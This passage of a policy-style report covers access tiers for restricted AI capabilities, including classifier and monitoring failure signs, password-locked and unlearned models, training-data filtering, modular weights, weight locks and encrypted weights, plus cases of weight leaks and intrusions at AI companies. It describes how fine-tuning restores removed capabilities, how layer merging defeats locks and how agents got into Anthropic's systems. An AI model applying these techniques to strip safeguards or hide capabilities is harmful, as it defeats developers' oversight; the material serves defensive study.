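A provider can avoid many of these problems by giving customers the model's results without letting them write prompts. Anthropic considers direct access the riskiest arrangement because a malicious user can try to steer the model. Its code-scanning product already provides results without direct access, listing each flaw with severity and confidence ratings. A person must approve every suggested fix before it takes effect. Security companies are also building Mythos into products that return only a specific result, such as an alert.

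The hospital engineer could use such a product without being vetted themselves. They might learn from it that the server was vulnerable and how to repair it, which is all most defenders need. The product would not show them a working exploit.

Intelligence agencies do something similar when they write a report for readers with lower clearances. They leave out how they obtained the information and pass on the conclusion, often below a printed "tear line" that separates it from the more secret version. A police force can then act on a warning without learning the informant's name.

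A patch reveals more than a well-edited intelligence report, however, because it shows which lines of code were wrong. Attackers can often work backwards from those lines to an exploit, as Epoch AI's researchers did with an open-weight model and public fixes for Firefox. The customer could also submit somebody else's code. Anthropic says the scanner is for code the customer owns, but its announcement describes no proof of ownership. An attacker could upload a popular open-source program and receive a list of flaws that its maintainers have not yet fixed. Checking ownership is simple for a company's private code but harder for open-source software, which anyone is allowed to copy and alter. For open-source projects, the provider could send serious findings to the maintainers first.

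Output-only access does not suit penetration testers, because their work consists of trying unexpected things. They need direct access, with the vetting and monitoring it requires. If a provider gives everyone else only finished results, its reviewers can concentrate on a much smaller group.

### Signs that a control is failing

No single control covers all these attacks, so the provider needs to know what each one misses and how it would notice a failure.

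| Control | What it catches | What it misses | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | A stranger with only a password | A user who lends or rents out an account | One account active in distant places at once |
| Role or workspace grant | Staff outside the approved team; guessed model addresses | Misuse by someone on the team | An account without a grant gets an answer from the restricted model |
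| Short-lived credentials | Old leaked keys | Theft of a session in use | Requests from an unfamiliar system |
| Classifier | Openly dangerous requests | Split tasks and new jailbreaks | Many similar blocked requests, then one that succeeds |
| Fallback model | Use of the strongest capabilities | Tasks that the weaker model can do | The weaker model completes blocked tasks |
| Monitoring over time | Repeated attempts and linked accounts | Attacks spread across providers | Victims or journalists discover misuse first |
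| Human review | False alarms and ambiguous cases | Misuse that nothing flagged | A growing backlog |
| Output-only access | Attempts to steer the model | Scans of other people's code | Customers scan code they do not maintain |
| Revocation | Further use by a known offender | A new account in another name | Requests succeed after a ban |

The Mythos Preview incident produced the clearest of these signs, because the public learned of it from a journalist. A low number of alerts is harder to interpret, because users may be behaving well or the monitoring may have stopped working.

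A provider can test its own access controls. It could regularly request the restricted model from an account that has no grant, revoke a test credential and time how long it keeps working, and spread a harmless simulated attack across several accounts. These tests are cheap, and staff who did not build the controls should run them without warning the people who monitor the alerts.

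## Enforcing tiers inside the model's weights

Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model, so a thief who copied the weights behind Fable would also have Mythos. A developer can instead give each tier different weights, so that the public version lacks the restricted capability. A jailbreak then cannot unlock that capability, and a thief who copies the public version gets a less capable model. Fable already works this way for flagged requests, which fall back to an older model.

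The table compares what someone would get by copying the weights behind the public tier.

| Design | What the copy contains |
|---|---|
| Same weights for every tier, with classifiers around them | The full capability, without the classifiers |
| Same weights, trained to refuse or to require a password | The full capability, after a little further training |
| Separate weights, trained without the restricted material | A model that lacks the capability until someone trains it back in |
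| One model with removable parts, all kept on the server | The full capability, if the thief takes every part |
| The same model with the restricted parts deleted | A model that lacks the capability until someone trains it back in |

Using different weights for different tiers protects only the lower tiers. The developer still has to guard the full version it runs for approved users. Even for the lower tiers, protection depends on how hard the capability is to restore by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples.

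### Passwords in the prompt

The simplest way to put tiers inside one set of weights is to train the model to use a capability only when the prompt contains a secret key. *SudoLM* (2024) did this with specialised knowledge. The model gave privileged answers to users who included the key in their query and refused to give them to anyone else.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), researchers trained models to show certain abilities only after a password, then tried to recover those abilities without it. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered them, even when the demonstrations came from a narrower field than the locked ability. Rewarding the model for better answers, without demonstrations, also often worked, though less reliably.

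A learned lock is therefore different from encryption. Encryption scrambles a file so that nobody can use it without the key, and a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, too many to try. A password-locked model still contains the capability in working form. Training has only taught it to withhold the capability when the password is missing, and anyone with the weights can reverse that with more training, without knowing the password.

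A password is safer on a hosted model, because users cannot change the weights. But the provider's account check controls access better, since it gives each user a separate credential that the provider can cancel. More recent research has mostly moved from hiding a capability to removing it, or to preventing the model from learning it.

### Unlearning

Unlearning methods are meant to remove knowledge from a trained model. One of them, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), disrupts the model's internal activity on a hazardous subject and is meant to preserve it elsewhere. Another, circuit breaking, trains the model to redirect its internal activity when it processes harmful text. Both take much less compute than training a new model.

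Unlearning methods tend to suppress knowledge rather than erase it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) used RMU to remove biology knowledge from a small model trained on Wikipedia. Fine-tuning restored the model's original performance on biology after only 50 steps, or rounds of changes to the weights. Users can also undo unlearning by accident. In *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly made circuit breaking ineffective.

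### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, Britain's AISI and the University of Oxford, tried to stop models from learning the material at all. They filtered the training text in two stages:

1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on risky biology. Software searched the training text for these terms and kept any document with fewer than two, which was about 92% of them.
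2. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 examples, read the remaining documents and removed those it considered hazardous.

Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search flagged, 8.4% of those in the main phase of training.

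The researchers measured what the models had learned with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that could be relevant to weapons. They first had to fix the test, because a model could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer. The filtered models did no better than chance on a version that stopped them from comparing the answer options. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

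The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. Adding false biology to the filtered models' training did not help, and often raised their scores on the real questions.

The biggest gap in the protection is that a filtered model can still use information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a passage containing each answer, and the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at using the passages, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together.

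This gap could be useful on a hosted model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could run a filtered model for everyone and let only trusted users connect it to a database of dual-use documents. The provider could then cut off a user's access to the documents without changing the model, much as an official with a need to know can lose access to a file. This would suit BioTIER's middle set of requests, but not the most dangerous set, which a provider should answer for almost nobody.

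Filtering training data works better for facts than for skills. A developer can remove papers about a virus, but a model learns to find software flaws partly by learning to program. A model trained without cybersecurity tasks gets no practice at them but still has the programming knowledge they rely on. Anthropic left these tasks out of Claude Opus 5's training, but it also used other measures.

### Confining a capability to removable parts

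With filtering, a developer that wants several tiers has to train a model for each, and a model still learns from any restricted documents the filter misses. Gradient routing deals with both problems by steering restricted knowledge into a part of the model that the developer can later delete.

In an early demonstration, *Gradient Routing* (2024) directed what a model with 0.7 billion parameters learned from 20 virology-related tokens into a small group of units. The researchers deleted those units and then retrained the model on some virology text. Its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was still 0.182 higher than before on hazardous biology but only 0.032 higher on general web pages.

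Shilov and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, improved the method in 2025. Their version, selective gradient masking, works as follows:

1. Label the training documents as restricted, ordinary or uncertain.
2. Reserve a small part of the model for the restricted subject.
3. On restricted documents, run the whole model but update only the reserved part.
4. On some ordinary documents, switch the reserved part off, so that the rest learns to work without it.
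5. On uncertain documents, train the whole model normally.
6. After training, set the reserved parameters to zero.

The researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, with biology as the restricted subject. After they deleted the reserved part, an attacker needed 350 steps to restore the model's knowledge of biology. That was seven times as many as after RMU, and the same number as for a model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science. The method took about 5% more computing power to reach the same general performance.

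It tolerates bad labels better than filtering does. In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model on English and Spanish children's stories, leaving a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, and then deleted the part of the model reserved for Spanish. Although the training data included 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, the remaining model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000. Once a part of the model specialises in a subject, even unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes that part.

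Both experiments used tiny models and harmless topics, so neither tested whether the method would remove a dangerous skill from a model that people would pay to use.

### Several tiers from one training run

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several fields at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module for each restricted field to every layer of the model, beside a large core that is always on. Text about virology always trains the virology module but trains the core only some of the time. The provider switches on the modules for each user's tier.

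With four modules, a provider can offer 2⁴ = 16 combinations from one training run. A biologist could have virology without cybersecurity, a penetration tester the reverse, and the public neither. Anthropic already grants access to cyber and biology capabilities separately, but it enforces this outside the model.

The researchers measured each combination by its compute ratio:

compute ratio = *L*⁻¹(loss of the modified model) / *L*⁻¹(loss of the ordinary model)

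Here *L*⁻¹ converts a loss into the number of training steps an ordinary model takes to reach it. A ratio of 0.6 means the modified model predicts text on a subject as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. An ideal system would score at least 1 on permitted subjects and 0 on restricted ones.

On a set of children's stories, GRAM averaged 0.95 on topics the researchers kept, compared with 0.96 for separately filtered models. In one example, a removed topic still scored 0.61 with GRAM and 0.65 with filtering, because a model can learn much of what it needs for one kind of story from the others.

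The team then trained models with 800 million parameters on web pages, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM roughly matched filtering and used a fifth of the computing power, since filtering required five separate training runs. When only half the text had labels, GRAM did better, with a ratio of 0.60 on restricted subjects compared with 0.85 for filtering. The gap between permitted and restricted subjects widened with model size, in models of up to five billion parameters.

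These results are promising but still some way from a working access tier. The fine-tuning attack used about half a million tokens, roughly 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used. The researchers expect a larger attack to recover some of what they removed. They did not test whether the separation survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The cybersecurity module learned from research papers, and the test measured how well the model predicted such papers, so a model could do badly on it and still be good at finding flaws in code.

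A developer can also train a core model on filtered data and then add a small adapter for each restricted field. Roland and colleagues found that adapters used one at a time worked about as well as GRAM, but switching on several together generally made each worse. Adapters have the advantage of being separate files, so a developer could publish the core model and keep the adapters on its own servers.

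FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, is modular so that organisations can contribute to a shared model without handing over their private data. Each organisation trains an expert, a module that learns from its data, alongside a frozen copy of a shared public model. The developer combines the experts into one model and can remove an expert if its owner withdraws. A developer hosting a model could separate access tiers in the same way, by removing an expert for users who aren't cleared to use it. This wouldn't restrict users who had downloaded the expert, because they could leave it in.

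### What it costs to put a capability back

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a ten-thousand-step attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models takes about ten hours on a single H200 chip, which costs about $50 to rent for that long. The attacker also needs suitable text and some skill in training models.

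The number of steps also depends on how the attacker trains. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights. At a rate of 0.00001, the strictly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model had not reached 60% on WMDP-Bio after 510 steps. At three times that rate, it reached 60% after about 126 steps. This result does not contradict the earlier figure of 10,000 steps, because the two teams scored the models differently. Filtering still lasted longest at the higher rate, where nine other methods, most of them forms of unlearning, failed after 20 to 66 steps.

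Filtering matters more for specialised biological models, which work with DNA or protein sequences instead of conversation. Chan and colleagues point out that such models cannot assess a user's intent or refuse a request. Developers of open-weight versions therefore rely on filtering, as Wei, Siegel and Henderson explain in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*.

Maiwald and colleagues tested the effect of leaving viral proteins out of the training data by training protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without them. One task was to predict how a mutation changes a protein. As the models grew, those trained without viral proteins improved only 36% as much on viral proteins as those trained with them, but 99% as much on other proteins. In the largest model, leaving out viral proteins made predictions much worse for retroviruses, the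 family that includes HIV, but hardly changed them for the family that includes influenza. A developer that checked only the average could wrongly believe it had removed knowledge of a dangerous virus.

Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored nearly all the lost performance. For the largest model, recovering the ability to predict missing parts of viral proteins cost $47 to $79. Recovering the ability to predict mutations would cost roughly $16 to $24 at the same computing prices. The cost rose with model size, but it would have to rise several thousandfold to stop a small company.

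Researchers have also attacked filters on published models. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left viruses that infect humans and other organisms with complex cells out of its training data. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* describes fine-tuning the model on 110 viruses that infect people. According to Chan and colleagues, the fine-tuned model had a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that evade the immune system. Nobody has an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the lost ability the attack recovered. Testers often got the protein model ESM3 to reconstruct known hazardous proteins without fine-tuning, by supplying part of the sequence and structure.

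How long filtering protects a model depends on whether an attacker can get the data the developer removed. Viral sequences are in public databases, so an attacker can get them. Filtering would give much better protection if the developer removed data that few people have, such as unpublished laboratory results.

### Making weights resist further training

Other researchers have tried to make fine-tuning itself fail. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveys 15 such defences and finds two strategies. Some defences try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour, while the others let it learn but try to make its general abilities collapse in the process, leaving the attacker with a useless model.

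Developers of these defences usually test them against an attack of fixed length. Zloczower and colleagues trained for longer. They applied six defences to four open-weight models and fine-tuned each defended model at three learning rates, making three passes through 9,000 harmful requests and answers. All 72 defended models finished more harmful than they started. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defended models ended almost as harmful as the undefended model.

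Exceptions included one defence that kept harmfulness low throughout on one model, and some attacks that succeeded only by damaging the model's general abilities. But a developer has to choose its defence before release, and an attacker can then try as many models, settings and training times as its resources allow.

Rosati and colleagues tried a more mathematical approach. Training goes wrong if each step is too large for the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply its slope changes as the weights change. If *L* is the maximum curvature, the best learning rate for basic training is about 1/*L*. Raising *L* 10,000-fold therefore forces the attacker to take steps 10,000 times smaller, which may be too small to have any effect. Their method, SpecDef, raises it in three steps:

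1. Choose a few of the model's layers.
2. In each one, multiply the largest singular values, which measure how strongly the layer amplifies its input, by a number such as 10,000.
3. Add a layer that cancels the change, so that the model's answers stay the same.

At that setting, attempts to restore hazardous biology knowledge to an unlearned version of Llama 3.1 made the model collapse at every learning rate tested. Locking the model barely changed its ordinary benchmark scores, and locking a model with 20 billion parameters took less than 15 seconds.

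An attacker who understands the lock can merge each altered layer with the one that cancels it, which restores the original. Rosati and colleagues also proved that hiding the lock better would not solve the problem. If the largest singular value is *M*, an attacker can reduce it to *M*^(1/*k*) by splitting each of *n* layers into *k* layers, which adds at most (*k* − 1)*n* layers. With *M* = 10,000 and *k* = 4, the value falls to 10, and undoing five locked layers adds 15 layers. Even if the defender makes *M* enormous, the number of layers the attacker must add grows only with its logarithm. Rosati and colleagues conclude that such locks can prevent accidental misuse but offer limited security against a determined attacker.

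Karatzikos, Vasilopoulou and colleagues (2026) tried the method on Evo 1, an earlier DNA model, in *Safeguarding open-weight genomic foundation models through weight locking*. They attacked the locked model with ordinary fine-tuning, with adapters and by splitting layers into chains of two, three and five, then tested it on three tasks involving human viruses. Chan and colleagues, who all worked on that experiment, report that the lock weakened the ordinary attacks but informed attacks recovered some of the capability. They recommend the lock only as a supplement to other safeguards.

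*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues at Apple, 2026) describes another method, which replaces parts of a model with deeper networks that give similar outputs. The new model is still practical to run, but training it takes much more memory and computing because training has to work backwards through every added layer. This makes it harder, but not impossible, for an attacker to retrain the model. An attacker might also avoid the lock by training an ordinary model on the locked model's answers.

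### Encrypted weights on approved hardware

Encryption can protect weights that leave the developer's computers if they go only to particular machines. A developer might give encrypted weights to a hospital that cannot send patient records to an outside service.

The developer encrypts the weights before sending them and keeps the key. The customer's machine needs processors that support confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory and shields it from the machine's own administrators. Before releasing the key, the developer asks for an attestation, a statement that identifies the hardware and the software running on it and is signed with a secret built into the chip. If the software is the approved version, the developer sends the key directly into the protected area. The weights are readable only there, so someone who copies the file from the disk can't read them.

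This arrangement could bind a tier to a machine as well as to a user. The approved software could include the classifier and the activity log, so the customer could not remove either without losing the key. The key could expire every week, letting the developer end access by not renewing it. A machine that never connects to the internet would need another way to renew the key, or the developer would have to accept that it could not cut that customer off early.

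The protection is weaker than the encryption, because the processor must decrypt the weights to use them. The customer owns the machine and can take it apart, and researchers have extracted secrets from protected processors by measuring their timing or tapping the connection to memory. A flaw in the approved software could also expose the weights, and everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer. A single successful attack would let the attacker copy the decrypted weights to any computer.

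Confidential computing does not stop an approved user from asking for an exploit and selling it, or from collecting the model's answers to train another model. It cannot be combined with open weights, because anyone who can freely download and alter a model must have it in readable form. It works best for a small number of known customers whose machines the developer can inspect.

### Which tiers survive release

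| How people get the model | What the developer decides before release | What it can change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Which capabilities each tier starts with | Users, safeguards and capabilities |
| Encrypted weights on approved machines | Which machines and software may run it | Renewal of keys, unless someone has extracted the weights |
| Public download | Training data, deleted modules and locks | Nothing in the copies people already have |

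With open weights, the developer can set only one technical tier, which everyone gets. It can publish a core model without the virology module and offer the module to vetted scientists through a hosted service. It can also attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but the model will work just as well for someone who ignores the licence.

After release, the developer cannot find every copy, and each copy can run without contacting the developer. O'Brien and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report's conclusion that "there is no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". Chan and colleagues add that monitoring, revocation and output screening all depend on the developer still controlling the service. If a safeguard proves weak, the developer can publish a better-protected version of the model, but the people the developer most wants to stop will keep the old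 one.

Many biological tools have already passed that point. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of 57 leading AI tools for biology, in which 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. It found no relationship between how open a tool was and how much it could help with misuse, which suggests that developers rarely weigh the risk when deciding how open to make a tool. *Position*, a paper on advanced biological models, argues for restricting their release because only a small community of researchers legitimately needs them. The argument is strong for a model that designs viral proteins but much weaker for a general model, where the same restriction would affect millions of people with no interest in viruses.

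Before publishing weights, a developer should therefore test the model that an attacker could make from them. The developer should fine-tune the model on the material removed from its training data, at several learning rates and for much longer than seems necessary, and also try supplying the missing information in the prompt. If the resulting model would belong in a restricted tier, the weights belong there too, unless an equally capable model is already free to download.

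## Thefts and leaks at AI companies, and how weights are guarded

In the two best-known leaks of model weights, the leaked copy came from someone outside the company that built the model. Most other thefts and leaks involved designs, internal messages or conversations.

| Case | What got out | How it came to light | Weights involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2023 | LLaMA models | A public download link | Yes |
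| Mistral, 2024 | An early model | An anonymous upload | Yes |
| Google, 2022–23 | Designs for AI chips and data centres | Google's search of its own records | No |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Possibly conversations | Staff found a recording device | OpenAI has seen no sign of it |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Salary data, messages and meeting transcripts | Anthropic's monitoring and the intruders' own report | No, according to Anthropic |

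The outsiders who reached Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 could use the model, but nobody has reported that they copied its weights.

### Two leaks from trusted recipients

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, in February 2023. It offered the weights to researchers under a non-commercial licence and decided on applications case by case. About a week later, somebody posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download them. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but within weeks programmers had the smaller versions running on laptops, and Stanford researchers had spent less than $600 turning the smallest into a chatbot that followed instructions.

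In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Other users noticed it behaved like models made by the French AI company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. The file was a compressed copy of an old model and carried a watermark, a hidden pattern that can help a developer work out whose copy leaked. Mensch did not demand the file's removal but suggested that the uploader credit Mistral.

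Neither leak did much known harm, because neither model was especially dangerous. Once a developer gives others readable weights, they are only as secure as the least careful recipient keeps them, so stricter checks on Meta's or Mistral's own staff would not have prevented either leak.

### Linwei Ding and Google's designs

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. He began copying confidential files three years later, while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The files, which included chip designs, described the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models. They could help a competitor build a training system, but they do not contain a finished model.

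Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The US Department of Justice announced his indictment in 2024 and accused him of secretly working with Chinese AI companies during that period. According to the indictment, pasting material into the notes program on his work laptop and converting the notes to PDFs helped him avoid detection.

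Google questioned Ding in December 2023 after it noticed a later upload. He said he had wanted evidence of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Google searched his earlier activity only after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company. That search uncovered the main theft, about 19 months after the first uploads.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Chhabria upheld the theft counts, each of which carries up to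 ten years in prison.

In October, the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*) while he was appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). Neither the sanctions nor the conviction recovers the files. The case shows that an insider can do serious damage without a foreign government's direction, so a security programme that looks only for spies would miss some thefts.

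### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) says that executives often discussed unpublished research and strategy there. OpenAI concluded that somebody had installed the device two days earlier.

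The room had no camera at the time, but other cameras had recorded an engineer near it about six times that month. He was not authorised to enter. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and the FBI says the camera filmed him checking behind the television. The company fired him, and the FBI arrested him on 9 October. OpenAI said in a statement that it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026).

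The engineer pleaded not guilty on 6 November to one charge of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). Later that month a judge granted him $1 million bail, citing insufficient evidence that he had spied for the Saudi government, as The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports. No court has decided who planted the recorder or why. Network monitoring would probably miss such a device, because a microphone can collect secrets without touching the company's computers.

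### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's systems

On 26 October 2026, Cathedral, a security startup founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, announced that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. The agents exploited third-party software for sales, personnel and IT. Cathedral says they reached pay and job-offer details, meeting transcripts, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*).

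Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of systems, but said it had never reached customer conversations, source code or weights. Anthropic also said Cathedral had overstated the national security implications and not disclosed all of its testing. Cathedral replied that it had looked at as little data as possible, in line with good research practice.

Anthropic and Cathedral also disagree about how easy the break-in was. Anthropic told the Washington Post that Cathedral had spent days attacking Anthropic's own software before giving up and turning to a supplier's (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Anthropic says its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because neither company has named the software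 or the flaws.

Even on Anthropic's account, the intrusion matters for the security of weights, because a spy can learn from messages and personnel records who works on a model, who is unhappy and whom to impersonate. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had reached similar material at OpenAI in early 2023 by entering an internal discussion forum. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the FBI or the public, because it believed the hacker had no ties to a foreign government.

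### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, identifies 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to tampering with hardware. It also defines five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker it should probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Resources RAND assumes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
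| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The two highest levels, SL4 and SL5, both concern attacks by states. SL4 might stop a government that tries its usual methods on dozens of companies, but a government that makes a single model a national priority could spend 100 times as much. RAND concluded that no company could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

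Defining a security level by the attackers it must stop has an advantage over a checklist, because a company can meet every item on a list and still be easy to steal from, as the CIA was when it lost its Vault 7 tools. But the levels need regular recalibration. RAND chose its team sizes before AI agents could find and exploit software flaws well. If ten people with agents can now do the work of 100, a system that met SL3 in 2024 may no longer meet it, even if its controls are unchanged.

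Later work has focused on the highest security level. The SL5 Task Force, a group of security specialists formed in 2025, has been turning RAND's outline into more detailed requirements for machines, networks, buildings, suppliers and staff. It aims to let developers prepare early, since a company cannot quickly rebuild a data centre after deciding a model needs more protection.

### What developers promise

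Developers' published commitments mostly fall well below SL5.

| Developer | Commitment | Main attackers outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), aimed at most criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders | States that specifically target Anthropic, a few exceptionally capable private groups, sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state |
| Google DeepMind | About SL2 for dangerous cyber or weapons abilities, rising to SL3 or SL4 for models that speed up or automate AI research | At SL2, organised criminals, insiders and capable states |
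| OpenAI | Strong controls for models it rates "High", without a RAND level | Not defined by RAND's classes |
| xAI | Protection against a motivated non-state thief | States |

These terms date from April 2025 for OpenAI, May for Anthropic, August for xAI and September for Google DeepMind. In 2026 Anthropic was still applying protections equivalent to ASL-3.

Anthropic's ASL-3 does not cover the threat from sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who have lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can obtain it. These employees are best placed to steal the weights. Anthropic narrowed the definition of ASL-3 shortly before first applying it, to Claude Opus 4. RAND says SL3 should stop insiders, so ASL-3 as written falls short of SL3, even if Anthropic's actual controls are better than its promise.

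Google DeepMind's commitment is easier to compare because it uses RAND's scale, but its lower requirement for cyber abilities, SL2, is hard to defend. SL2 is meant to stop one professional with a budget of $10,000. A model that writes working exploits would be worth far more to a criminal syndicate, as the $2 million contract for one of the tools Peter Williams stole suggests.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, predicted that a leading American developer would be at about SL2 in early 2026 and working towards SL3. The developer is invented, so this is weak evidence, but it agrees with the published commitments. When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it gave SL5 as an example of a standard that one company might be unable to meet alone, citing RAND's judgement.

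Designers of access tiers should therefore assume that a determined major state could obtain the weights. Checks on users can still keep the model from criminals and careless customers, but they would do little against a government that steals the weights and runs them on its own computers.

### What protection costs in research time

Restricting who can copy the weights is the least disruptive way to reduce the risk from insiders. If one employee in 1,000 would steal weights given the chance, a company that gives 1,000 people access has a 63% chance of including at least one thief. With 50 people, the chance is about 5%. RAND also recommends keeping all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems. Most researchers lose little, because they can send requests to a model without being able to copy it. Those who study or change a model's internal workings are affected more, because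 they may have to ask a colleague to run an experiment or wait for a place on an approved machine.

Two-person approval means that nobody can open or move the weights alone. Anthropic made it part of ASL-3. Suppose 100 researchers each need two approvals a day, and each approval takes a colleague five minutes. The checking takes about 17 hours of staff time a day, or roughly two full-time jobs. If researchers also wait half an hour for each approval and can do nothing else, they lose another 100 hours a day. A company can save most of this time by approving a program once and letting it run repeatedly, as long as it isn't changed. Two-person approval protects the weights only if people examine what they approve.

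Limiting how fast data can leave a company's network makes weights harder to steal because the files are so large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief could send it out in about 13 minutes over a fast office connection of ten gigabits a second. At one megabyte a second, the transfer would take nearly 12 days, which gives the company time to notice. A thief could compress the file, as whoever prepared the leaked Mistral copy had done to some degree, but even at a quarter of its size it would take three days to send. The same limit would make a researcher wait 28 hours to send a 100-gigabyte dataset to a university, so researchers would need a separate, supervised route for large transfers.

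Computers isolated from the internet give stronger protection but slow research more. Researchers routinely download software and data, and on an isolated system someone has to inspect each item and carry it in. If an inspection takes a day, a bug that needs four successive downloads takes most of a week to fix. Isolation is also more practical for training a model than for selling access to it, because a hosted model has to exchange data with customers. It does not stop someone with a portable drive, and Williams used one to take exploits from Trenchant's isolated network.

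Rules about devices deal with that gap. A company can issue managed laptops that run only approved programs, block portable drives and keep phones out of sensitive rooms. Alerts on bulk copying into a notes program might have caught Ding earlier, and regular searches of meeting rooms would help find hidden microphones. These measures take little time on an ordinary day, but they cause longer delays when a researcher needs an unusual tool and the security team takes a week to review it.

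The main drawback of screening staff is that it delays hiring. A commercial background check usually takes days and a government clearance takes months, though a developer can let new staff start on less sensitive work while they wait. But Google would have learned little from screening Ding when it hired him, because he started copying files three years later. Records of foreign travel, outside jobs and unusual copying would have been more useful.

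Separate project groups limit what any one insider can learn. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had restricted discussion of its o1 model to staff admitted to the project, and that some found it hard to work when they had access to either everything or nothing. Groups that cannot talk to each other may repeat experiments or miss a fault that another group has already found. This affects safety researchers most, since they often need to compare several models. A developer could admit a few of them to every group, but those few would then know a great deal.

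Fewer copies, two-person approval and data limits deserve priority because they protect weights directly without slowing most researchers. Isolation and strict project groups slow many more people, so they make the most sense for models whose theft could cause lasting harm.

### Should laboratory staff hold clearances?

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called for intense vetting, security clearances, secure workplaces and strict separation of projects at AI laboratories. He argued that China would otherwise steal the most important advances, and that private companies could not hold off a state's full intelligence effort.

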